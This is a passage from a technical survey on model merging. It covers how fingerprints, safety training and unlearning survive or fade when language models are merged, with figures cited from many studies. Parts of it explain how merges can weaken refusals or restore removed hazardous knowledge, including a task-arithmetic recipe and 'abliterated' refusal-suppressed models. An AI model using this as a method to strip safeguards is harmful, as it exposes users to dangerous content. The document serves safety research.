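*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the ZJUKLAB team) compares different kinds of fingerprint. One uses prompts built from rare tokens, all with the same fixed answer. Another, HashChain, uses ordinary questions, and a cryptographic hash assigns each one its own answer word. The paper's own method, also called DNF, makes the model respond with a fixed phrase only when a prompt combines a particular style, such as Shakespearean prose or computer code, with a hidden cue.

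They merged a fingerprinted Mistral model with Mistral's instruction-tuned version. The HashChain fingerprints had largely vanished by a merge weight of 0.5 under task arithmetic, and by 0.6 under TIES. The rare-token fingerprints held up much better. For the Shakespearean version of DNF, Xu and colleagues repeated the test on three model families. The figures are the share of fingerprint prompts that still worked under task arithmetic:

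| Merge weight of the fingerprinted model | Mistral | Llama 3 | Falcon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 1% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 18% |

In the Llama model, changing the merge weight by a tenth took the fingerprint from working nearly always to almost never. Testing only an even merge would have made the fingerprint look robust.

### Why some marks survive

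Xu and colleagues explain the difference by entanglement: rare tokens have little to do with the model's general behavior, so merging disturbs the fingerprint less. The simplified calculation used earlier for a single answer shows why this should matter. Suppose that, on the same logarithmic scale, the planted response trails the model's usual response by a before the owner plants the mark and leads by b afterwards. It then takes the lead in the merged model once the mark's coefficient exceeds

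c* = a / (a + b)

A mark that takes over at a coefficient of about 0.45 has a lead slightly larger than its original deficit, while one that takes over only at 0.8 has a lead a quarter the size of its deficit. The calculation is too simple to predict these figures, but it separates how far the model has to move from how far past the tipping point the training pushes it, and an owner can influence both.

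Rare prompts allow a large b because they never come up in normal use, so an owner can train on them for a long time without much harm. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, put 1,024 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B and found that prompts made of random tokens lowered its general benchmark score the least. Natural English prompts with random answers lowered it more, which Nasery and colleagues attribute to the large changes needed to make the model give such unlikely answers. They therefore chose answers that were uncommon but already possible for the model, with an average probability of 1.4%, which reduces a in the formula.

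The rarity of the prompt can't fully explain how well a fingerprint survives merging. Xu and colleagues measured each kind of prompt's perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. The code-style DNF prompts had a perplexity of 13 and the HashChain questions 38, yet the code-style fingerprint survived merging better. This is likely because the model must learn a separate answer to each HashChain question, whereas every DNF prompt trains the same response. Training repeatedly toward one response could change the weights more, and more consistently.

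The watermark had a harder task than any of the fingerprints because it had to override the model's normal answer to every question. WizardMath's half of the merge pulled toward its own normal answers to all those questions. The limit on how far each weight could move may have mattered less. If the largest weight in a block is 0.4, rounding to 8 bits lets each weight move by up to about 0.003, more than the 0.002 that Yu and colleagues found typical of instruction fine-tuning.

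What happens to a skill in a merge also depends on how much its weights overlap with those the other parent uses. Zaman and colleagues estimated which weights two BERT copies used for each skill and scored the overlap from 0 (entirely separate weights) to 1 (identical use). The overlap for the ordinary task was 0.81 in one pair of copies and 0.77 in another, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 for their separate shortcuts. The shortcuts overlapped less, as expected, but the difference was modest, so even skills that only one copy had learned relied heavily on weights the other copy was using.

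The results also depend on the models in the merge. Under TIES at a merge weight of 0.1, the Shakespearean fingerprint worked on 100% of prompts in the Falcon merge, 8% in the Llama merge and 4% in the Mistral merge. A fingerprint's survival in one merge is therefore poor evidence that it will survive another. The three merges differ in both the original model and the sibling, so either or both could explain the gap.

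### What unlearning most resembles

Unlearning is more like the watermark and HashChain than the rare-token fingerprints. A forget set on biology or news is ordinary text, and the original model has strong answers to questions about it. Those answers are in θ0, so every parent except the unlearned one contributes them at full strength. The developer also can't train far past the tipping point without damaging nearby knowledge, which keeps b small. The facts the original model knew most confidently have the largest a, so if b is about equal across a forget set, they would return first as the unlearning coefficient falls.

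Fine-tuning shows a similar difference between the fingerprints. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the fingerprinted Mistral models on either of two ordinary instruction datasets, the rare-token fingerprints still worked on every prompt, while the HashChain fingerprints worked on none. Most of what RMU had removed from Zephyr also came back after fine-tuning on unrelated text, so RMU's unlearning, like the HashChain fingerprints, held up poorly under fine-tuning. This is only suggestive evidence about merging, because resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to merging.

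Like the durable marks, RMU has a single target. It pushes all forget-set text toward one random vector, much as every DNF prompt leads to one phrase. Methods such as NPO lower the probability of each answer separately, which is closer to HashChain's separate pairs. If the single response is what protected DNF, RMU's forgetting might survive a merge better than NPO's at the same unlearning coefficient, although RMU's updates are small and affect only a few layers.

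Forgetting could survive merging better on TOFU than on WMDP, so TOFU results could mislead an experimenter. TOFU's questions name invented authors, and these names act somewhat like rare prompts because they would not appear in the ordinary data a sibling was trained on, while WMDP's questions use the ordinary vocabulary of biology and computing.

Fingerprinting has a lower standard for success than unlearning, even when the fingerprints survive well. In the method Nasery and colleagues use, the owner picks each fingerprint's answer at random from a few candidates, so the chance that an unrelated model matches it is at most one divided by the number of candidates. With 100 fingerprints and three candidates each, their bound puts the chance of wrongly claiming an unrelated model below one in a million if the owner requires more than 60 matches. The owner can therefore lose over a third of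 the fingerprints and still prove ownership, but unlearning would have failed if a third of the removed hazardous knowledge came back.

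## What happens to safety training when models are merged?

Developers fine-tune most chat models to refuse harmful requests. This safety training resembles unlearning because it happens late in training, changes the weights only slightly and stops the model from producing certain content. Researchers have merged safety-trained models with many others and counted the harmful answers afterwards, so there is much more evidence about merging them than about merging unlearned models.

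### When one parent lacks the safety training

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the subject. It tested several popular merging methods and found that a merged model picks up a misaligned parent's harmful behavior along with its skills. Some merging methods search for the best merge weights by testing candidates on sample data. Hammoud and colleagues add synthetic safety examples to that data, treating safety as one more skill, so that the search also favors merges that refuse harmful requests.

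This study's finding concerned merges with a misaligned parent, but later papers sometimes cite it for a stronger claim. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, say it found misaligned merges even when each parent was safe.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *LED-Merging*. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained chat model, with a mathematics model and with a coding model from the same family, and tested the merged models on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The chat model alone gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the requests. The table gives the corresponding percentages for the other models.

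| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 42.0% | 61.3% |
| Merged with the chat model by task arithmetic | 26.5% | 38.0% |
| Merged by TIES | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| Merged by Model Stock | 36.0% | 17.3% |
| Merged by LED-Merging | 21.0% | 14.8% |

The merge with the coding model moved 42% of the way from the chat model's rate to the coding model's with task arithmetic, and 59% with TIES. On a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the task arithmetic merge moved only 17% of the way, so the apparent loss of safety depends heavily on the test. Model Stock was the worst rule for the mathematics merge but one of the best for the coding merge. Ma and colleagues tuned each method's settings, so the merge weights behind these figures probably differ.

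LED-Merging scores each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the model's prediction error on a sample of safety, mathematics or coding data. It keeps a parent's change to a weight only if the weight scores highly in both that parent and the base model, and drops the change if the weight passes this test for more than one parent. In the paper that proposed the method, the merged models gave fewer harmful answers than the chat model.

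*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) presents the same kind of merge as an improvement in safety. Interpolating between the changes from specialist training and those from safety training made medicine and finance versions of Llama 3 safer, with little or no loss of specialist skill. Ma and colleagues' results can also be seen as an improvement, since merging with the chat model cut the coding model's harmful answers from 61.3% to 38.0%. Merging a safe model with an unsafe one usually produces a model that is safer than the unsafe parent but less safe than the other.

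### Between an instruction-tuned model and its base

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained base models to undo the overconfidence caused by instruction tuning, which here includes safety training, without losing accuracy. They mainly used SLERP and varied the merge weight in steps of 0.1.

As a safety check, they ran Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier, and ToxiGen, which uses machine-written hate speech. A higher ToxiGen score means a safer model. The table also gives Gemma's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those on format and length.

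| Merge weight of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Gemma, IFEval | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 20.9 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
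| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

When the instruction-tuned Gemma was merged with the pretrained Gemma at 10% weight, it lost 65% of the ToxiGen gain from instruction tuning but less than 2% of the gain in instruction following. Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain at the same weight. Someone who tested the merged model only on instruction following would have seen almost no change.

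In the simplified calculation for a single answer, a behavior that disappears before the coefficient falls to 0.9 has a lead of less than a ninth of its original deficit. Instruction tuning may therefore have done only just enough to improve the ToxiGen score. The test itself is another possible cause, because Gemma's score hardly changes between merge weights of 0 and 0.5 and appears to be at the bottom of the scale there. ToxiGen also covers hateful language rather than refusals of dangerous requests, so these figures can't show the point at which refusals disappear.

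The merges that scored best on general benchmarks lost the most on ToxiGen. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, peaked at 44.3% at a merge weight of 0.4, compared with 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model and 42.4% for the pretrained one. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a simple default. At both weights, Gemma's ToxiGen score was no better than the pretrained model's. The CLIP experiment had the same problem, since tuning for general accuracy would have brought back the forgotten knowledge of airplanes.

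WMDP scores barely changed, staying between 56 and 59 for Gemma and between 58 and 63 for Qwen. Hu and colleagues conclude that merging does not release dangerous abilities significantly beyond those of the base model. However, these models had not undergone unlearning. Both parent models could answer the questions about equally well, so their merges could too. The stable scores therefore don't show whether unlearning survives a merge.

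Hu and colleagues' sweep is still useful as a control. It corresponds to the merge without unlearning in the missing experiment, with the pretrained model as the original and the instruction-tuned one as the sibling. Since merging alone hardly changed the WMDP score, a much lower score in a merge with an unlearned checkpoint would probably be due to the unlearning update.

### Merging safety back in

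Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and merging can restore them. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three safety-trained chat models on reasoning, medical conversations, code and the use of software tools. They then merged each fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from.

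The medical version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost the most safety. The original chat model gave no harmful answers to the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. After fine-tuning on doctor-patient conversations, it answered 30.06% of them harmfully, and a linear merge with the original chat model reduced this to 0.32%. On HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, the share rose from 1.22% to 38.85%, then fell to 4.06% after the merge. The merge also made medical answers slightly closer to the doctors' answers.

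Farn and colleagues chose the merge weight using only performance on the medical task, with no safety data. The refusals still came back, because the original model had them and the merge shrank the update that had damaged them. Applying the same method to an unlearned checkpoint could also unintentionally bring back the removed knowledge.

SLERP did worse than linear merging, leaving 5.76% harmful answers on AdvBench. Since the two methods give nearly the same result for models this close together, the validation data probably led to different merge weights. The other chat models had less to repair. After the medical fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B gave 1.41% harmful answers on AdvBench and Qwen2.5-7B gave 0.77%.

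Dilution removed the side effect, the loss of refusals, but the medical skill survived. It's unclear whether an unlearning update would persist like the medical skill or disappear like the loss of refusals. Unlearning is intended, as the medical skill was, but it also suppresses something the original model could do, as the loss of refusals did.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) repairs only the layers where fine-tuning has damaged safety. For each layer, it subtracts an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's to get a direction for safety training. It then projects the layer's fine-tuning update onto that direction and computes the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. If the similarity is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, it merges the layer with the same layer from a second copy of the chat model, fine-tuned on a public set of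 safety examples.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers on the DirectHarm benchmark from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE reduced the rate to 8.8% and left mathematics accuracy at 78.5%. A full merge with the chat model, which Djuhera and colleagues based on Farn and colleagues' approach, reduced it to 13.5%. SafeMERGE could achieve a lower rate than the original chat model because the model it merged into the fine-tuned one had received additional safety training.

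Choosing layers by how far fine-tuning had moved them worked much worse. Harmful answers fell only to 17.4%, and mathematics accuracy dropped to 42.1%. This agrees with the finding on unlearned language models that the distance the weights move is a poor guide to whether unlearning will last. Plain linear merging was the most dependable merging rule. TIES worked for Llama-2 on mathematics but failed for the same model on medical questions and for every other model tested.

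### Which parents have the safety training?

The apparent contradiction between the results above can be explained by which models in the merge had the safety training. In Farn and colleagues' merges, the original model had it and the fine-tuned copy had lost part of it. In Hu and colleagues' merges, only the instruction-tuned parent had it. The outcomes fit the rule that a merge preserves what the parents share and weakens what only one of them has.

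When all the parents descend from the same safety-trained model, merging should do little damage to safety training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) merged task models of this kind and found almost no harmful answers without an attack. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) reports that merged models did well on both safety and general measures in many languages, though the balance between the two varied with the merging rule.

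Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found that a behavior specific to one parent model can survive an equal-weight merge. They fine-tuned one copy of Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and another to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, then merged the two.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Prompts graded correctly |
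|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 28.7% | 0.3% |
| Refusal specialist | 88.0% | 0.8% |
| Grading specialist | 0.8% | 77.0% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 12.7% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 0.6% |
| DARE, then TIES | 85.3% | 0.8% |

The linear merge kept 88% of the refusal specialist's gain over the starting model, although the other parent hardly refused anything. It kept only 16% of the other parent's gain in grading. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between the two task vectors. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, but the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer. Where the two had opposite signs, the merged update took the refusal vector's sign 73.5% of the time.

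To test this explanation, they retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, about as many as the grading specialist was trained on. Large weight changes became about forty times rarer, but the linear merge still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. DARE followed by TIES reached 20.0%, while refusals fell to 29.2%. The size of the updates therefore matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because an even linear merge halves both updates whatever their size. The grading specialist also had to override Gemma's usual way of responding. The starting model graded 0.3% of prompts correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably wasn't producing the required format. Like the watermark, grading may need most of its update to appear.

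More refusal training also helped the gain in refusals survive the linear merge, which kept 88% of it after 262,000 examples and 62% after 9,000. Training a behavior well past the tipping point seems to protect it during merging.

The refusal update had a length of 0.84 to 1.41 in each of Gemma's 26 layers, which implies a total length of roughly 4 to 7, compared with roughly 1 to 2 for the grading update. Chen and colleagues measured unlearning updates 0.28 to 1.31 long in a model of similar size, excluding pruning. In a TIES merge with a heavily trained sibling, an unlearning update would therefore be closer in length to the grading update, which lost. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in design.

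| Merge | Who has the safety training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model with its pretrained base (Hu and colleagues) | Only the instruction-tuned model | ToxiGen score falls sharply, often to the base's level |
| Chat model with mathematics or coding specialist (Ma and colleagues) | Mainly the chat model | Usually more harmful answers than the chat model |
| Fine-tuned chat model with its original (Farn and colleagues) | The original in full, the fine-tuned model in part | Refusals largely return |
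| Task models from one safety-trained parent (Zhe and colleagues) | All parents | Almost no harmful answers without an attack |
| Refusal specialist with grading specialist (Choudhary and colleagues) | Mainly the refusal specialist | Most refusals survive |

Merging an unlearned checkpoint with an ordinary sibling is closest to the first row, because only one parent has the unlearning update. The other rows could mislead a builder into expecting unlearning to survive the merge. Models fine-tuned from a chat model all start with its refusals, but a sibling of an unlearned checkpoint starts without the unlearning update. Merging the same kinds of models could therefore leave refusals intact but restore the removed knowledge.

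### Protecting alignment during the merge

Roy and colleagues propose AlignMerge, which makes safety a constraint on the merge. It starts from a safety-trained model and looks for a change δ to its weights that minimizes

L = Lgeo + λalign·Lalign + λbud·Lbud

The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists it combines. The second penalizes changes in directions that matter for safety, and the third adds a penalty if a measure of alignment falls below a chosen level. The λ factors weight the last two terms.

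Distances in the first two terms depend on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in each direction of weight space alters the model's output probabilities. Roy and colleagues illustrate this with two weights, the first of which is critical for safety. The penalty for changing them by Δ1 and Δ2 is 9·Δ1² + Δ2², so a change of 0.1 adds 0.09 if made to the first weight and 0.01 if made to the second. The merge can therefore adopt most of a specialist's change to the second weight while barely moving the first, whereas ordinary linear merging would shrink both changes by the same factor.

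Roy and colleagues report that AlignMerge improved alignment and lowered toxicity compared with TIES, SafeMERGE and other methods across five model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. It also matched or exceeded the best specialist on instruction following, reasoning and helpfulness. Removing the second term made the merged models drift much further in safety-related directions. Removing the third preserved the geometry but let the alignment measure fall below the chosen level.

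The main measure of alignment is the Alignment Quality Index, which is high when a model's hidden representations of safe and unsafe prompts form tight, well-separated groups. AlignMerge uses the same index in its third term, so an improvement on it is partly built in. The results for toxicity and alignment as judged by other language models are more independent evidence.

AlignMerge also needs a model that already has the desired property, and it penalizes movement away from that model. For unlearning, that model would be the unlearned checkpoint, and the directions to protect would have to come from the forget set. Measuring every change from θ0, as is usual, would instead protect the model that still has the knowledge.

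### How far refusal training resembles unlearning

Safety training and many unlearning methods seem to change a model in a similar way. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work that describes safety fine-tuning as a small, structured edit to the feed-forward weights, which leaves ordinary inputs nearly unchanged but deflects unsafe ones toward refusal. RMU's edit to the hidden representations is similarly selective. The work Roy and colleagues cite also lists unlearning as a way to do safety training, alongside the preference-training method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO.

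Training on harmless data can weaken both safety training and unlearning. Fine-tuning on medical conversations or mathematics brought harmful answers back, much as fine-tuning revived the knowledge that RMU had suppressed in Zephyr. In both cases the original ability had remained available. Gemma scored 56.2 on WMDP before instruction tuning and 56.4 after it, so the model's safety training evidently hadn't removed the hazardous knowledge.

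Refusal training and unlearning also have different objectives. Refusal training teaches one general response to many requests, and developers can use hundreds of thousands of examples. Unlearning has to suppress particular knowledge while leaving nearby knowledge intact. For example, a medical model that has forgotten a dangerous method involving a pathogen must still answer ordinary questions about that pathogen. This makes unlearning more like Choudhary and colleagues' grading task, which required fine distinctions, than their refusal task, although RMU falls somewhere between the two because it uses a single target vector.

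A refusal is also easier to restore than a fact is to remove. Once a chat model begins an answer with an apology, it usually continues to refuse, so the merge only has to change the opening words. A merged model that has regained a removed fact shows no such early sign, so a tester has to ask about that fact to find out.

Refusal rates are a poor substitute for tests of forgetting. A merged model can refuse a question about a pathogen and still contain the answer, so a low rate of harmful answers would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. If a merge weakened refusals but preserved the unlearning, the model would answer such questions but get them wrong. Experimenters need a test that refusals don't affect, such as multiple-choice questions scored by the probability the model assigns to each option.

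Refusal training and RMU can also differ in which layers they change. In Choudhary and colleagues' model, refusal training changed all 26 layers, while RMU edits only a few. A merge weight that varies by layer could therefore keep most of the refusal update and lose most of RMU's edit, or the reverse.

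## Does such a merge give anyone knowledge they did not already have?

A merge that brings back removed knowledge may still do little harm if people can easily get that knowledge elsewhere. Hu and colleagues make this argument about merging an instruction-tuned model with its pretrained base, which weakens the safety training. Anyone can already download the base model, which they call the "Safety Floor", so in their view a merge adds no new risk to the community, and any merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

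For unlearning, the original model θ0 takes the place of the base. If θ0 is public, someone who wants the removed knowledge can download θ0 and query it without merging anything. This argument assumes that θ0 is public and that the merge is no more dangerous than θ0. It also compares the merge only with what people could download if they looked, so it leaves out people who never looked.

### Can a merge be worse than the floor?

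Hu and colleagues' own measurements don't quite support the word "inherently". Every merged Gemma model scored higher than the pretrained Gemma on WMDP, by up to 2.6 points, and every merged Qwen model scored lower than the pretrained Qwen on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. These gaps are small and could be noise, since merges at neighboring weights are nearly the same model and tend to make the same errors. However, their main finding is that merges often beat both parents on general benchmarks, and they give no reason why hazardous knowledge should be an exception.

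When a merge includes an unlearned checkpoint, any part of the unlearning update that survives should lower the merged model's score on the forgotten subject, so the merged model will usually contain no more knowledge of that subject than the sibling or θ0. The exception is a recipe that reverses the update, as task arithmetic can when the builder uses the unlearned checkpoint as the reference model for two or more siblings.

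### The person who does the merging

The floor argument is most convincing for the builder, who must already have the sibling's weights to merge it and can get the answers from the sibling alone. Siblings are also easy to find. Crisostomi used 27 public models descended from Mistral-7B for one set of merging experiments.

A merge could still give the builder a combination of abilities that neither parent model had. Suppose a developer improves a model's reasoning and unlearns dangerous biology in the same release. An older related model retains the biology knowledge but reasons less well, and merging the two might combine that knowledge with the better reasoning. How much this matters depends on how much merging usually improves a model.

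Hitit and colleagues tested this with the kind of merge a hobbyist might make. They took four Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion weights and collected twelve public fine-tunes of each, made for different and sometimes conflicting purposes. They merged random selections of two to twelve fine-tunes, with 15 selections for each size, and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks. Of the six merging methods they tried, only task arithmetic reliably beat the original model, and its average gain across the benchmarks was generally less than 1%. The largest gain on any one benchmark was 13%, from a merge of all twelve fine-tunes of the smallest Llama.

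So a casual merge is unlikely to make a model much better at using the knowledge it regains. A builder who picks specialists deliberately can do better, as the MergeBench results showed, but could also look up the facts with the sibling and pass them to the stronger model. Merging saves that builder some effort but adds little they could not already do.

The fine-tunes that Hitit and colleagues collected include "abliterated" models, whose makers edited the weights to suppress refusals. Merging an unlearned checkpoint with one of these could weaken both its refusals and its unlearning. Even then, the builder could already get the answers from the abliterated model.

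### How common merges are

The answer changes once the builder publishes the merge, because other people use it without having chosen its parents. How many users this affects depends on how often people download merges.

Most public merges are on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the site's 200 most downloaded models of each week from June 2020 to August 2025, about half of all downloads. Merged models made up 3.8% of these downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relationships among 1.86 million models on the site and reports that merges are "considerably more rare" than other descendants, such as fine-tunes. Both counts include image and audio models, which are merged less often.

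Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that merging was about 35 times more common in language models than in vision models. Merged language models also had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) studied 143 members of the Qwen2.5-7B family, 81 of which were merges. That sample overstates how common merges are elsewhere because it came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where people compete for high scores and merging is an easy way to gain a few points.

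### What a merge's description records

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader of a merge can list its parents in the `base_model` field of the model card, the file used to build the model's page. The site then labels the model as a merge and shows it among the descendants of each parent. The field contains only the parents' names, not the merge weights or the merging rule, which determine the unlearning coefficient.

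The recipe may be in a separate file. In *Merge multiple sources of parent models*, Hugging Face user XR describes how one family-tree tool searches for a model's parents. The tool checks the `base_model` field, then the page's tags, then two possible recipe files, and stops at the first source that yields anything. XR suggested combining all the sources. As it stands, someone using the tool could see an unlearned parent's name without seeing the recipe that halved its update.

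Many pages lack even the names. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on the site specify a parent, although some of the rest have none. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. The problem has persisted as the site has grown. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated inventories for the models with observable reuse in a snapshot of 2.9 million. The inventories' metadata scores averaged only 40%.

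None of these studies counts the public merges that have an unlearned parent, so it is unknown whether any exist. Hugging Face lets users filter models by base model, so someone could check each published unlearned checkpoint for merges that list it. Finding none would prove little, since uploaders can leave the field blank. Any merge they did find would still need testing, because the parent's name doesn't show how much of the unlearning survived.

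A model's weights can reveal only part of its ancestry. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a test that uses only weights to tell which of two related models descends from the other, using other models in the family as "witnesses". With a single witness, it correctly identified merges made by TIES or SLERP as descendants of their common ancestor about 96% to 97% of the time. It does not identify which models went into the merge, so it can't show whether an unlearned checkpoint was among them.

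### People who trust the description

Suppose a company that runs a tutoring service for teenagers wants a model that can't help with dangerous pathogens. It finds a merge whose page lists an unlearned checkpoint as a parent, assumes the merge also lacks the knowledge, and deploys it. If the merge has regained the knowledge, the company's customers can get answers that the unlearned checkpoint couldn't have given them. Most of them would never have downloaded a sibling model and run it themselves.

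Hu and colleagues' argument fails for these customers. An ordinary sibling would have exposed them to the same knowledge, but a company that chose one would know that the model still had it, and could add a filter or restrict the service. The page's mention of an unlearned parent could lead the company to skip those precautions.

The mistake is easier to make when a model has many generations of ancestors. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 5% of language models are at least five steps removed from the model their family started with. If one person merges an unlearned checkpoint evenly with a sibling, and two others in turn merge the result evenly with further siblings, the unlearning coefficient falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and then 1/8. The final model's page would normally list only its direct parents. A user who traced the family back would find the unlearned checkpoint, but only an eighth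 of its update would be left.

Derived models also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's on average. If the original model's page warns that the unlearning needs retesting after any change to the weights, that warning could easily be missing from the pages of later merges.

Hu and colleagues urge anyone who uses a merge to test its safety rigorously first. If one parent was unlearned, that means running the same forgetting test on the merge that the developer ran on the unlearned checkpoint. This takes far less effort than reconstructing the recipe and works even when the page is wrong.

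### Material that someone has a duty to delete

The floor argument is about how dangerous one model is compared with another. A request to delete someone's personal data, or a publisher's demand to remove a book, is about whether a particular party may keep distributing the material. If a person has a right to have their medical details removed from a model, a company can't refuse on the grounds that another website still carries them.

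Experiments on merging can't settle whether privacy or copyright law places such a duty on someone who publishes a merge. If it does, the builder could breach the duty unknowingly, for example by choosing the unlearned checkpoint because the developer had removed the material, then restoring that material by averaging in a sibling. It would be no defense that the sibling was already public, because its publisher might be in breach too.

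The kind of material matters too. Cheng and Amiri's results suggest that a merge restores facts before exact wording, so a merged model might reveal a patient's diagnosis but still be unable to recite a chapter of a novel. The restored facts could be the subject of a privacy claim but might not be relevant to a claim about verbatim copying.

Even where the argument seems to hold, what the developer offers can change. A developer who receives a deletion request might replace the published θ0 with θu, and a merge that recalls the material would then no longer duplicate something the developer still offers. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others were built on, or about 5%, had been deleted from Hugging Face while their descendants remained. The page for one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion had 3,038 broken references pointing to it. The researchers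 add that a deleted model's weights can be restored from its descendants.

Fine-tunes of the original model therefore keep its knowledge after it is withdrawn, and merging is only one way that knowledge can spread further. However, a merge that lists the unlearned checkpoint as a parent can look compliant when an old fine-tune doesn't, so someone checking for copies of the removed knowledge might overlook it.

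Developers can't rely on license terms to pass the duty on to later versions either. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the license differed in 15% of them. Most changes were from restrictive terms toward permissive ones, and some apparently breached the parent's license. Google's Gemma license, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the agreement, yet Gemma's descendants often appear under licenses without that condition. A requirement to keep certain data out of all future versions would probably be no more reliable.

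### When only the unlearned model is public

If a developer never releases θ0, Hu and colleagues' argument has no basis, because a merge that restored the removed knowledge would make something public that wasn't public before.

Ordinary merging is unlikely to give anyone new knowledge. Every public fine-tune contains the unlearning update, so averaging them doesn't dilute it. The merge is safe here because none of the merged models has the removed knowledge, which is the opposite of the reason Hu and colleagues give.

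This protection works only if every earlier version that held the knowledge stays private. Suppose a company publishes a pretrained model, turns it into a chat model, and unlearns dangerous biology only from the chat model. The pretrained model is still available and contains the biology knowledge, so anyone can merge it with the chat model, as Hu and colleagues did with Gemma and Qwen. The floor argument then applies again, but anyone willing to download the pretrained model could already get the knowledge from it.

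Fine-tuning can also bring some of the knowledge back, and a merge can then add up several partial recoveries. Suppose three people fine-tune the unlearned checkpoint on unrelated data, and each fine-tune happens to undo a share r of the unlearning update. An even average of the three still keeps 1 − r of the update. Task arithmetic with the unlearned checkpoint as the reference and λ = 1 adds all three changes in full, so it keeps only

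1 − 3r

If r is 0.3, each fine-tune keeps 70% of the unlearning update and might still fail to answer, while the merge keeps 10% and might answer almost as well as θ0. The merge would then give people knowledge that none of its parents could show. The recipe is also realistic, since Hitit and colleagues added up to twelve fine-tunes at full strength.

No experiment has tested this, and the calculation assumes that fine-tuning undoes the unlearning by reversing its changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on the retain set can restore most of what RMU removed, but they measured the model's answers, which could also recover through other weight changes. If the three fine-tunes restored the knowledge through unrelated weight changes, adding them together might restore less knowledge than calculated, or might just damage the model.

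## Can unlearning be made to survive a merge?

Someone who merges an unlearned checkpoint usually knows the merge recipe and can calculate how much of the unlearning update the merge removed. They can repair the merged model, or plan the work so that merging never dilutes the update. The developer doesn't know what others will merge the checkpoint with, and so has to build protection into it before they do.

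### Repairs by the person merging

The cheapest repair is to add back the missing part of the unlearning update. If the merge left it with coefficient c, the builder computes

θrepaired = θmerged + (1 − c)·τu

Restoring the unlearning update to full strength after a linear merge gives θ0 + τu + Σ wi·τi and leaves the siblings' changes as they were. The builder needs both θ0 and θu to compute τu, but no training data and hardly any compute. Task arithmetic can produce the same model in one step, with θ0 as the reference, normalization off, a factor of 1 for the unlearned checkpoint and wi for each sibling. TIES has no single coefficient to correct, so it is simpler to merge only the siblings with TIES and then add τu.

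In the six-weight example, adding half of τu to the even linear merge gives a total change of

(−0.03, 0.015, 0.03, 0.04, −0.04, 0.02)

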